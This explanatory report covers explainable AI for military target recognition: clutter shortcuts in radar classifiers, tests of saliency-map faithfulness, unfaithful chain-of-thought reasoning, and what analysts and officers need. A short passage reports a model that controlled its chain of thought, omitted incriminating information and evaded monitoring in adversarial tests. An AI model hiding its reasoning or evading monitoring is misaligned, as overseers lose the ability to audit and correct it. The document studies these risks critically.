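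Later researchers tried to find out how much deep networks do this. Guo and colleagues trained a simple network that classified 93.80 percent of the test images correctly. They made a Grad-CAM map for one correctly classified T-72 tank, which highlighted part of the background as well as the tank. This suggests that the network may have used the background, but one coarse map of one image is too little evidence to be sure.

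Belloni and colleagues started with a network that classified 98 percent of the test images correctly. They then blacked out the vehicle, its shadow or the background clutter in the images. Removing the shadow reduced accuracy least. According to Shaya, accuracy fell to 27 percent without the vehicle and almost as far, to 33 percent, without the clutter. Some of the drop may come from the blacked-out areas themselves, since the network had never seen such images in training.

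Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, put a number on the clutter's share. They calculated Shapley values with just three players: the target, its shadow and the clutter. With so few, an exact calculation needs only eight versions of each image. To hide a region they filled it with weak random noise, because black would look too much like a shadow. They then divided each region's Shapley value $\phi_i$ by the total size of all three:

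$$\text{share}_i=\frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}$$

Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest clutter share and the best test accuracy, 98.2 percent, but its target share was only 27 percent. AM-CNN had a target share of 53 percent and a clutter share of 27 percent, and its accuracy was almost as good at 97.2 percent. An armed force therefore cannot tell from the accuracy figure whether the target or the clutter has the larger share in a network it has bought.

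Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the target with that of the ground around it:

$$\mathrm{SCR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\text{mean target brightness}}{\text{mean clutter brightness}}$$

A target four times as bright as the surrounding grass has a target-to-clutter ratio of about 12 decibels. In MSTAR, each vehicle type has a similar ratio in the training and test images, so a network can use the ratio to identify the type. When Li and colleagues randomly rescaled the clutter to keep the ratios for all types between 11 and 14 decibels, the clutter contributed less to the networks' decisions. The larger networks still relied on it, apparently because they had learned the texture of the ground, which rescaling doesn't change.

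Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*. They reported that their network, also trained on MSTAR, classifies only from target information and that the clutter "plays no role in it". They based this on Grad-CAM heat maps and also used LIME and SHAP to examine the network.

Both sides could be right about their own networks. Li and colleagues' figures show how much the choice of network matters. Image preparation matters too. They found that contrast enhancement, which brightens the target and some clutter points, made one network rely less on clutter. Cropping would have a similar effect, because trimming an image close to the vehicle leaves the network little grass to learn from.

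The explanation methods may also account for some of the disagreement. Heat maps show credit pixel by pixel, and clutter covers far more pixels than the vehicle. If the vehicle covers 1,000 pixels with 15 units of credit each and the clutter covers 15,000 pixels with one unit each, the two regions contribute equally, but the overlay shows the clutter at one-fifteenth of the vehicle's brightness, too dim to notice. The clutter in MSTAR images seems to carry evidence spread thinly in this way. Shaya trained networks on images with a square cut out of the middle, and enlarging the square from 64 to 96 pixels a side lowered accuracy only from 74.9 to 73.3 percent, even though the larger square left only a frame 16 pixels wide.

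Explanations also depend on what a method substitutes for a hidden region. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues ran nine explanation methods on six radar classifiers. Most maps concentrated on the vehicle, but they varied greatly between methods. Kernel SHAP divided the image into squares so large that some covered both vehicle and ground. Many of the other methods used a black image to represent missing evidence, so they could not credit a shadow even if the network depended on it. Dark grass probably loses some credit for the same reason.

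For these reasons, heat maps are weak evidence that clutter plays no role. Changing the clutter and measuring accuracy is a better test. Shaya reports that when Geng and colleagues swapped the clutter in the test images, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent.

However, Panati and colleagues were responding to a claim that networks classify MSTAR targets *solely* from clutter, and none of these measurements support that claim either. Shaya's network reached 98.5 percent when given only a square around the vehicle, so the vehicle is enough for a high score. But training on whole images does not force a network to use only the vehicle.

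### What happens in a new place

The ATRNet-STAR paper contrasts its dataset's five scenes with MSTAR's single grass field. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, images without the vehicle, and images of little besides the vehicle. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly.

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
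| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

More varied data did not remove the shortcut. A network shown no vehicles still identified the correct vehicle type, out of 40, 63 percent of the time when the scenes were familiar. In the last row, the networks were trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Removing the background in this case raised accuracy by eight percentage points.

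The network given whole images scored 96.8 percent on held-out images from its training scenes but 74 points lower on the new scenes, and removing the background recovered only eight of those points. One reason may be that ground and shadow still filled about two-thirds of the visible area in the "vehicle only" images, since the visible square was 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle was 45. The vehicles themselves may also have looked different because of nearby reflections or other viewing conditions. An analyst who sees a heat map that avoids the ground therefore cannot conclude that the label will be reliable on unfamiliar terrain.

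Foundation models, which are large networks that learn from a broad collection of data before developers adapt them to a task, may not cope any better. One of them, SARATR-X, learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden parts. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR and 67.5 percent on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points more than Shaya's original network, which learned first from ordinary photographs. With whole images, the two were about equal. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the result shows only that it can extract more from the background when there is nothing else to see. In new scenes, it scored 16.8 percent on whole images. Shaya's study is a single-author preprint that tests one foundation model with one training recipe, but the official ATRNet-STAR benchmark gives SARATR-X a similar 19.5 percent.

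An armed force could run the same checks on its own data during acceptance testing. They require two extra training runs but no heat maps.

### Explanation methods adapted to radar

Some researchers keep the heat map and change how they compute it. *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping* describes SCC-CAM, which adds noise with the statistics of radar clutter to the whole image, a little more at each step, until the network's classification changes. It then weights each feature map by how much the noise changed its response. This avoids black patches, which no radar would record. When the ResNet18 network was given only the highlighted parts of MSTAR images, its confidence fell by an average of 52.8 percent with SCC-CAM, compared with 60.5 percent with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. The new maps therefore capture more of what the network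 relies on, but they still leave out a lot.

*A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for CNNs on SAR images* (2025) presents another such method, MS-CAM, and reports that it reflects the network's key regions more completely and preserves more detail of the target. Such detail can mislead, because an overlay shaped to match the input image will resemble the vehicle whether or not the network used the vehicle. A map that marks the grass instead may be correct, since Bauer and colleagues argue that a map can be valid even if it does not fall where an expert expects.

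Belloni and colleagues made maps for groups of images. They rotated the MSTAR images so that all the vehicles faced the same way, moved a small black square across them, and recorded the share of images the network still classified correctly with the square at each position. The critical areas varied with vehicle type and orientation, but the top of the vehicle and the side facing the radar mattered most. An engineer can check this against physics, since the side facing the radar returns much of the signal.

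Other researchers want explanations in terms of scattering centres. At high frequencies, the total echo $E$ is approximately a sum of echoes from a limited number $p$ of reflectors:

$$E(f,\phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{p}E_i(f,\phi;\theta_i)$$

Here $f$ is the radar frequency, $\phi$ is the viewing direction, and $\theta_i$ contains the properties of one reflector, such as its position, strength, length and orientation. Guo and colleagues propose finding the region a network relied on and then fitting this model to it. The analyst could then read "a straight reflector four metres long" instead of seeing only a bright smear on a heat map.

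They also outline a network that has to work with such reflectors from the start. One layer estimates the reflectors' properties, and the next layer classifies the vehicle from them. Training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{rebuild}}+\lambda_2\lVert A\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises reflectors from which the software cannot rebuild the original image, and the third keeps the list of reflectors short by penalising their total strength $A$. This comes closer to the understandable models that Rudin recommends, although the layers that find the reflectors remain opaque. Guo and colleagues propose it as a research direction and give no accuracy figures.

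A list of reflectors does not tell an analyst which vehicle parts produced them. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* argues that ordinary scattering centres have no order and no link to components, and calls for a representation that ties them to an aircraft's parts and their fixed arrangement. *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets* (2026) discusses predicting a target's reflectors from a three-dimensional model of it. If this works well enough, software could show the analyst which bright points a launcher should have at a given viewing angle and which are missing. But this requires a geometric model of the enemy's launcher, and Guo and colleagues note that libraries of such models are hard to build for targets whose owners do not cooperate.

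*PASTE* (2026) builds scattering into a detector, which predicts a map of important scattering structures that people can inspect. In its examples, the map is bright on ship outlines and docks and faint on buildings and water. Training taught the network to match marked scattering points, so the map's close match to those points shows that this part of the training worked. It is weaker evidence about whether the detector found a particular ship for the right reasons.

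Explanations can also show why a detector is unsure. *Uncertainty Exploration* (2023) uses a Bayesian detector, which treats the model's internal numbers as uncertain and reports how much its answer varies. A masking method called U-RISE then marks the scattering features that make the detector unsure. An analyst might learn that a label is doubtful because of a bright patch where a vehicle meets a barn, and look there first. This helps only if the stated uncertainty rises when the model is wrong, for instance on a vehicle type missing from its library. Oveis and colleagues deal with missing types more directly, using a classifier called Openmax that can label an object "unknown". They then retrain the network on the unknown objects together with old examples that they choose using their LIME-based measure.

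### Infrared, sonar, radio signals and tracks

An infrared image has recognisable outlines, so a heat map on it is easier to read than one on a radar image. However, how warm a vehicle looks depends on what it has been doing. If all the launchers in a training set had just driven into position, a network could learn to identify launchers by their hot engines. The heat map would mark the engine, which would seem like sensible evidence, but the network could still miss a launcher that had been parked all night.

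In imaging sonar, as in radar, an object on the seabed gives a bright echo and casts a shadow, so methods that hide regions with black have the same blind spot. With listening sonar, software usually turns the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is over time, on which steadily running machinery leaves thin lines. A heat map can highlight one of these lines, and an experienced sonar analyst can ask what machine makes that tone. The MSTAR problem could still occur if all the recordings of one vessel come from the same place on the same day, because the background noise would then identify the vessel just as the grass identifies the tank.

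A radio receiver produces a long series of measurements, and marking individual ones would mean little. Explanations work better when they refer to properties such as frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. Masking methods can replace one property at a time, though the result may be a signal that no real transmitter emits.

The natural unit for explaining a movement track is a stretch of the route. A counterfactual explanation for an analyst might be that the software would not have flagged this lorry if it had not stopped at the depot. Location is an obvious shortcut for a model, which can learn that anything leaving a certain yard is suspicious. Shaya mentions forthcoming work that matches ships in satellite radar images to the identification signals they broadcast. In that work, location and ship size explain much of what the models learn.

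With fused data, each explanation covers only one stage. Suppose software combines the radar's launcher score, a warm engine in the infrared image and a radio intercept into one threat score. Shapley values can divide that score among the three sources and might show the approving officer that the radar contributed most. But they cannot show that the radar classifier relied on the grass, because the fusion software received only the classifier's score. The officer would also need the explanation from the radar stage to find that out.

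## Does an explanation show what the model actually used?

Suppose the overlay on the barn image covers the vehicle neatly and is brightest along what looks like the launch rail. This explanation is *plausible* because it looks like a good reason to an analyst. It is *faithful* only if the network actually used the rail. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input.

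An explanation can look right without being faithful to what the model used. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of breast scans, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) warn that a heat map may overlap a tumour merely because of the image's structure or the way software prepared it. An explanation can also be faithful but look wrong, as when a heat map marks the grass around a tank because the model relied on the grass.

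A plausible but unfaithful explanation can be worse than none for someone who approves recommendations. Suppose an officer receives 100 launcher labels, 90 of them correct. The explanation overlay covers the vehicle in all 100 cases because it would cover any bright object, so it doesn't help her distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. Without the overlay, she would know that she had only a label, and she might open the other imagery and catch six of the ten errors. With it, she feels that she has already checked, so she opens the imagery less often and catches three. These numbers are invented, but the same harm can occur whenever she counts the overlay as extra evidence.

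For most networks, nobody knows what the correct overlay would look like, so researchers have to test overlays indirectly. An overlay that misrepresents what the network used can pass any of the usual tests.

### Randomising the network

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, so they hold everything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map which explains what a network learned should change when random numbers replace the weights. They randomised the layers one after another, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps each time.

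Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave the same maps even when the whole network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues' sharper version of Grad-CAM. The unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a network. Analysts might well prefer such maps because they trace the vehicle crisply.

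In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels for more than 95 percent of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Some explanation maps for these networks still highlighted sensible-looking parts of handwritten digits.

Passing the weight test is weak evidence that an explanation shows what the model used, because the test gives noisy maps an advantage. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method producing random dots would get an excellent score, since two sets of random dots do not resemble each other.

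Binder and colleagues also argued that a good saliency map should not change completely when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, so a faithful map leaves the lake dark both before and after the randomisation. When they hid parts of the image and measured how the model's score changed, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients. These are fair reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they don't explain why a map should stay the same once nothing the network learned is left.

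### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test hides the parts of an image in the order a map ranks them, from most to least important. If the map is faithful, the class score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the parts in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both tests along with RISE.

Suppose the barn image has four patches and the launcher score is 0.1 when all are hidden. Showing the rail adds 0.1, the cab 0.1, the shadow 0.2 and the grass 0.4, for a full score of 0.9. This network relies mainly on the grass. One explanation map ranks the vehicle's parts first, as an analyst would, and another correctly ranks the grass first.

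| Patches hidden | Score, hiding rail, cab, shadow, grass | Score, hiding grass, shadow, rail, cab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Area under the curve | 0.625 | 0.375 |

With $s_k$ as the score after hiding $k$ of $n$ patches, the area is

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}$$

A smaller deletion area is better, so the plausible vehicle map scores worse than the grass map. In the insertion test, a larger area is better, and the vehicle map again scores worse, with 0.375 against 0.625 for the grass map. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which would give −0.25 for the vehicle map and 0.25 for the grass map.

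The example works so well because each patch adds a fixed amount. Now suppose that the network returns 0.9 whenever it sees either the rail or the grass, and that the explanation names only the rail. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two measures that apply here:

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

$s(x)$ is the score for the whole input, $x^R$ is the input with only the parts that the explanation names, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without those parts. Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness both count as evidence that an explanation is faithful. Showing the rail alone leaves the score at 0.9, so sufficiency is 0, which is a very good result. Hiding the rail also leaves the score at 0.9, so comprehensiveness is 0, which is no better than naming nothing.

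Shanklin and colleagues prove that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is for. An officer approving a target should probably care more about comprehensiveness, because it would show that the launcher label would have appeared even without the rail.

The result also depends on what replaces the hidden parts. Poolpol and colleagues tried several replacements on a network that classifies breast scans, using five kinds of saliency map that explain the score for one class. When they replaced patches with black, the deletion areas for these maps ran from 0.346 to 0.358 and a random order scored 0.355, so the test barely distinguished the methods from chance. When they removed patches from the network's internal calculations, which its design allowed, the random order scored 0.512 and the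 two best methods scored 0.336.

Whether Grad-CAM or a rival method ranked first also depended on the replacement used, but the gaps were tiny and the error margins overlapped. The near-tie with chance matters more. The study used one network, which classified only 57 percent of its test scans correctly, though a map can still accurately show what a weak network used.

Choosing what to replace pixels with is harder in overhead images. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) blacked out part of a field in an aerial image, and the network's certainty that it showed farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. Much of the image was still visible farmland, and the network had presumably never seen a black rectangle in a field. Klotz and colleagues add that a value of zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image. They also cite a review of about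 200 publications on explainable AI in remote sensing, in which only 16 studies measured the quality of explanations and most relied on visual inspection.

A saliency map can also pass insertion and deletion tests without helping the analyst tell a launcher from a harvester. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that these tests measure how much features influence a class score, but not whether the explanation distinguishes that class from a similar one. If both vehicles have wheels and the map highlights the wheels, hiding them could lower the scores for both classes.

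An explanation method that scores well on average may still do badly on a single image. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked whether such tests rank explanation methods the same way from one image to the next in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, a study sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence. Their statistic is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48. When they hid the *least* relevant pixels first, an edge detector scored best. The experiment used one network and very small photographs, and they present it as proof only that the tests *can* be unreliable. Still, an analyst has to judge the one overlay in front of her, and the method's average over 10,000 other images is weak evidence about it.

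Repeating the test with pixels deleted in random order takes little extra work and provides a baseline. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) did this for several networks. The heat maps for one of them, a DenseNet, had a deletion area of 0.544, slightly worse than the 0.508 for random order. The heat maps for a small vision transformer scored 0.221, much better than the 0.480 for random order. A vendor's deletion score can't be interpreted without this baseline.

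### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also build a network so that they already know what it relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of one age group and trained a network on them. To confirm that the network used the tag, they added it to X-rays of other age groups. They counted a network as relying on the tag only if adding it switched the prediction to the age group tagged in training in more than 85 percent of cases. They also tested stripes and a blurred background, and repeated the experiments on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

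Saliency maps could reveal a visible shortcut when the researchers knew about it and looked at images that contained it. The maps were less effective when the shortcut was blur. They also gave false alarms, marking the shortcut even for a normal network that ignored it.

The results were worst for a user who does not know what to look for. On images without the tag, the methods did not reliably distinguish the defective network from a normal one. In another study, 200 people rated whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to deploy, and one of two groups was warned about possible shortcuts. No explanation method helped the unwarned group detect shortcuts, and only explanation by named concepts helped the warned group, when the shortcuts were visible.

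*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts. But even if an explanation contains evidence of a shortcut, someone has to notice it. In the MSTAR dispute, researchers could test whether the model relied on the grass because they already suspected that it did.

Newer experiments vary how much a network depends on the shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block to between 0 and 100 percent of the training images, in steps of ten percentage points, and trained a separate classifier at each level. The more a classifier depends on the block, the less credit an explanation should give to the real contents of the image. One method, which approximates the classifier with a weighted list of named concepts, did the opposite on a set of face images, with a correlation of −0.84. When every training image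 had the block, the classifier performed very badly on clean images, and the explanation gave very large weights to concepts that the classifier no longer used.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports a better result that is relevant to fused data. Its method divides credit for a classifier's decision between the image and text inputs, and raises a flag when the division differs from the usual one. A hospital marker planted in chest X-rays shifted most of the credit from the text to the image. The method flagged every case with a shortcut in the image and 73.8 percent of those with a shortcut in the text, with no false alarms, although the test groups were small. However, it needs a set of normal cases for comparison. If every image in that set has the same grass, the usual division already reflects reliance on the grass, so the method raises no flag.

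Finding a planted tag shows that an explanation method can find a small, distinct object, but a natural shortcut may be spread thinly over thousands of pixels, as the clutter in MSTAR seems to be.

### Agreement between methods

An analyst who doubts one overlay might ask for a second from a different method, but the two will often differ. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed. Practitioners seemed to have no principled way to resolve these disagreements.

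Agreement between explanation methods would be more reassuring if the methods were independent, but many share assumptions. For example, many replace parts of the image with black, which makes them overlook shadows in radar images. Developers can also train a model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement a training objective, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree. If a vendor has trained a model this way, two matching overlays are weak evidence that either one is right. Disagreement is more useful, because if two methods give contradictory answers to the same question about the same output, at least one is misleading.

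### Explanations that language models write

Armed forces are also trying out language models that answer questions about images and documents. An analyst can ask the model why an object is probably a launcher and get a fluent explanation, which may take three forms. A *rationale* is a justification the model writes for its answer, often after giving it. A *chain of thought* is text the model produces before answering, so the answer can depend on it. A *citation* points to a source outside the model, such as a page in a manual.

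A rationale has the weakest link to the answer. If the model writes it after answering "launcher", the rationale's text cannot have influenced that answer. The model writes a likely continuation, and good reasons for calling something a launcher are a likely continuation whether or not the model used them to reach its answer.

A chain of thought may or may not show how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which someone adds a misleading hint to the question and the model changes its answer to match, but the chain of thought stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. In a targeting office, the hint might be a line in the tasking message such as "suspected launcher site". The model could call a vehicle a launcher because of that line but give the vehicle's axles and rails as its reasons. The analyst would then think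 the image had confirmed the suspicion, when the model had only restated it.

Researchers also edit the chain of thought. They ask for an answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake, or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler (*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, 2026). If the answer stays the same each time, the model probably did not need the reasoning. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the reasoning affected it, but the model may still have used other information that it left out.

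The faithfulness of a model's written reasoning varies by task and model. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, while other work has found "performative" reasoning, which continues long after the model has settled on its answer. If this holds for images, written reasoning deserves the least trust when the model can assign a label immediately. Reviews also disagree about the effect of model size. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports evidence of unfaithful reasoning especially in larger models, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger models were generally more faithful. Buying a larger model is therefore not a dependable way to get faithful reasoning.

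For models that take images, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) used a second language model to check whether each final answer followed from the stated reasoning. Some answers were correct even though the reasoning pointed to a different one, and some wrong answers followed from their reasoning. This check is useful and easy to automate, but it only catches contradictions, so reasoning that supports the answer would pass even if it had no influence on it.

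*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a stronger test. A tester changes a factor that was decisive according to the model's reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For example, if the stated reason for the label "launcher" is that the vehicle has four axles, the tester can give the model the same report with two axles. If the label stays the same, the axles were not decisive. Testers could do this in bulk before accepting a system, though an analyst on shift probably couldn't. The test also covers only the factors included in the model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors.

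Stated reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model at the time, OpenAI reported that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor. The model was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. It also evaded monitoring in some tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI stressed that most of this evidence comes from such adversarial tests and that the model was better behaved overall, but called for ways to audit models without relying on their stated reasoning. Some outside experts told Fortune (2026) they feared the model's design would set a precedent and lead to models whose reasoning people cannot read at all.

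These tests concern models that hide misbehaviour, which is a different problem from mislabelling a harvester. But an armed force that plans to use a model's written reasoning as its explanation cannot assume that the next version's reasoning will be as readable as the current version's.

### A model that cites a manual

A citation avoids part of this problem, because a person can check it without knowing how the model works. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline system for the Brazilian Air Force that cites its sources. It helps analysts use a manual for identifying electronic equipment, such as radars, antennas and command posts, in reconnaissance images. Software splits the manual into overlapping passages and stores each with its page number. When an analyst asks a question, the system finds the 20 closest passages, reranks them with a slower, more precise model, and gives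 at most five to the language model, which writes an answer with references.

In a pilot study, four air force image analysts and the system took the same ten-question multiple-choice test on electromagnetic waves and antennas. The analysts had the manual at hand. Dantas and colleagues report in their summary that the system matched the human score of 8 out of 10 in 7.1 minutes, against a human average of 26.5 minutes. However, only one analyst scored 8, and the other three got every question right.

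The 7.1 minutes also came from a mode in which the model gave only the letter of its answer. When it had to add a justification of two to four lines, which Dantas and colleagues call essential for auditing, it took 20.3 minutes and lost most of its speed advantage. A smaller model scored 7 without justifications and 5 with them. Dantas and colleagues suspect that an early error in the written justification led to a wrong answer, but with only ten questions and a different randomness setting in each mode, the two-point gap could easily have another cause.

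No analyst used the system in the pilot. The analysts wrote a target report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6 out of 7, so it is reasonable to look for help. The test of that task with the system's help is still to come, as are automatic checks of whether its answers stay faithful to the manual. The pilot shows that the system can run on a laptop and answer most questions about a manual, but not that analysts identify radars better with it or would notice its mistakes.

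If the analyst opens the cited page, she can check that the passage exists, comes from the current edition and supports the answer. She doesn't need to know whether the passage influenced the model. The model might have answered from its training and then attached a suitable page. In that case the citation would misrepresent how the model reached its answer, but the rule on the page would be just as valid. This gives a citation an advantage over a heat map for someone who has to decide whether a recommendation is right.

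She has to open the page itself because the Brazilian system uses a small vision-language model to turn the manual's diagrams into text, and the stored description of an antenna may be wrong even when the diagram is right. She also cannot see what the search missed. If a sixth passage that the search missed contains an exception to the rule, the answer may be wrong even though the passages she can see support it well.

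The analyst also cannot use the manual to confirm what is in the image. If the system's answer cites a page for the rule that a dish of a certain shape and width belongs to a height-finding radar, the analyst can check the rule there but still has to measure the dish.

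## What does an operator need to know before acting on a recommendation?

Before forwarding a launcher label, an analyst has to decide whether it is right. A faithful account of how the network produced the label gives her only part of the information she needs. The six questions below cover most of what she needs to know, with invented answers for the vehicle by the barn.

| Question | A useful answer |
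|---|---|
| What did the system detect, and with which sensor? | One object about 14 metres long, on a single radar pass; no camera image |
| How old are the data? | 40 minutes |
| What else could it be? | A combine harvester |
| What speaks against the label? | No bright line where a launch rail should reflect the radar |
| How well does the system work in these conditions? | On farmland in this area, 7 of the last 10 launcher labels were correct |
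| What further look would settle it? | A radar pass from the other side, or an infrared image |

A heat map leaves out nearly everything in this table. Some of these answers can be given without explaining the model, since the age of the data comes from a time stamp and the record of correct labels comes from analysts' later checks. Both are easy to display and can matter more than the network's reasoning. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 27 kilometres away after 40 minutes, so a correct label may no longer help anyone find it.

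### What each role needs

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, have asked intelligence staff what they need. *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), by Knack, Carter and Babuta, recommends different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*. The paper also recommends that analysts help test prototypes.

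*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the institute, drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and government officials. It also included an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to the output of an imaginary classifier in an election-security scenario. The study excluded tactical and operational decisions, so its findings may not apply to an officer who has ten minutes to approve a target.

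**The image analyst** can examine the original image, so she benefits most from information that helps her interpret it, such as the viewing angle and pictures of a launcher and a harvester from that angle. Hughes and colleagues think analysts should also have error rates, the origin of the training data, and the model's precision and recall. Precision is the share of launcher labels that are correct, and recall is the share of real launchers that the model finds. She can't study these figures while assessing an image, but software could reduce them to one line about the current conditions.

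The operator also needs practice at identifying vehicles herself. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced analysts for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* and warned that AI systems should not interfere with how analysts gain expertise. If an operator only sees vehicles that software has already boxed and labelled, she may get little practice at telling launchers from harvesters, a skill she needs when the label is wrong.

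The approving officer may never see the image. She needs the analyst's conclusion, the best evidence against it, the time of the last sighting, and whether an independent source agrees. Hughes and colleagues describe how analysts could condense the technical detail for such a reader by reducing the many metrics to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combining these into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help determine the standard probability terms in the final report.

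A single accuracy rating is quick to read, but it can hide how much accuracy varies with conditions. If a model is right 95 percent of the time over desert and 60 percent over snow, its overall rating may look acceptable, so an officer approving a target in snow needs to see the rating for snow.

**The legal adviser** has to judge whether the object is a lawful target and what an attack might do to civilians nearby. She needs to know which facts a person observed, which ones software inferred, and when anyone last checked for civilians. Software may also offer her a conclusion. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a scenario in which a chat assistant applies the rules of engagement. The assistant reports that an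 enemy armoured vehicle beside a school is not an eligible target, and later that a hostile convoy elsewhere has become one. The user checks the second report and approves the target.

An adviser would want to see the text and date of each rule, because the white paper warns that outdated or incorrect sources can lead to inappropriate suggestions. She would also have to ask what evidence there is that the convoy is hostile. If a classifier has mislabelled civilian lorries, the assistant can apply the right rule and still reach the wrong conclusion.

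The commander decides about the system as well as about particular targets. The officials in the exercise were in a similar position, and they scrutinised the AI's output much more than they would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret and wanted other evidence to corroborate the results. A minority asked how the model had been used, evaluated and trained, while one official felt unable to decide because they knew "so little about AI". The officials generally treated the output as a reason to investigate further, not as enough for high-stakes action. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching.

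Hughes and colleagues recommend short expert briefings just before important decisions. When a target appears during operations, there may be no time for one, so a commander should decide beforehand where staff may use the system, what error rate is acceptable, and when they must find a second source.

| Role | With a few minutes | With hours or days |
|---|---|---|
| Image analyst | Original image, age of the data, runner-up class, warning about untested conditions | Reference images, other sensors, error rates by terrain and viewing angle |
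| Approving officer | Best evidence for and against, last sighting, any independent confirmation | The analyst's written reasoning and a second analyst's opinion |
| Legal adviser | Evidence of military use, civilians nearby, time of the last check | Civilian movements over several days, text of the rules, other ways to attack |
| Commander | Whether the system has passed tests in these conditions, and the cost of waiting | Record of right and wrong recommendations, expert briefing |

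### Why a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90 percent chance

Suppose a system watches 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It detects 95 percent of the military vehicles and raises a false alarm for 2 percent of the others. That gives 95 true alerts and 198 false ones, so only about 32 percent of the alerts are correct:

$$P(\text{military}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{0.95\times0.01}{0.95\times0.01+0.02\times0.99}\approx0.32$$

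The false alerts outnumber the true ones because there are 99 civilian vehicles for every military one. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were military, the same system would produce 950 true alerts and 180 false ones, so 84 percent of its alerts would be correct.

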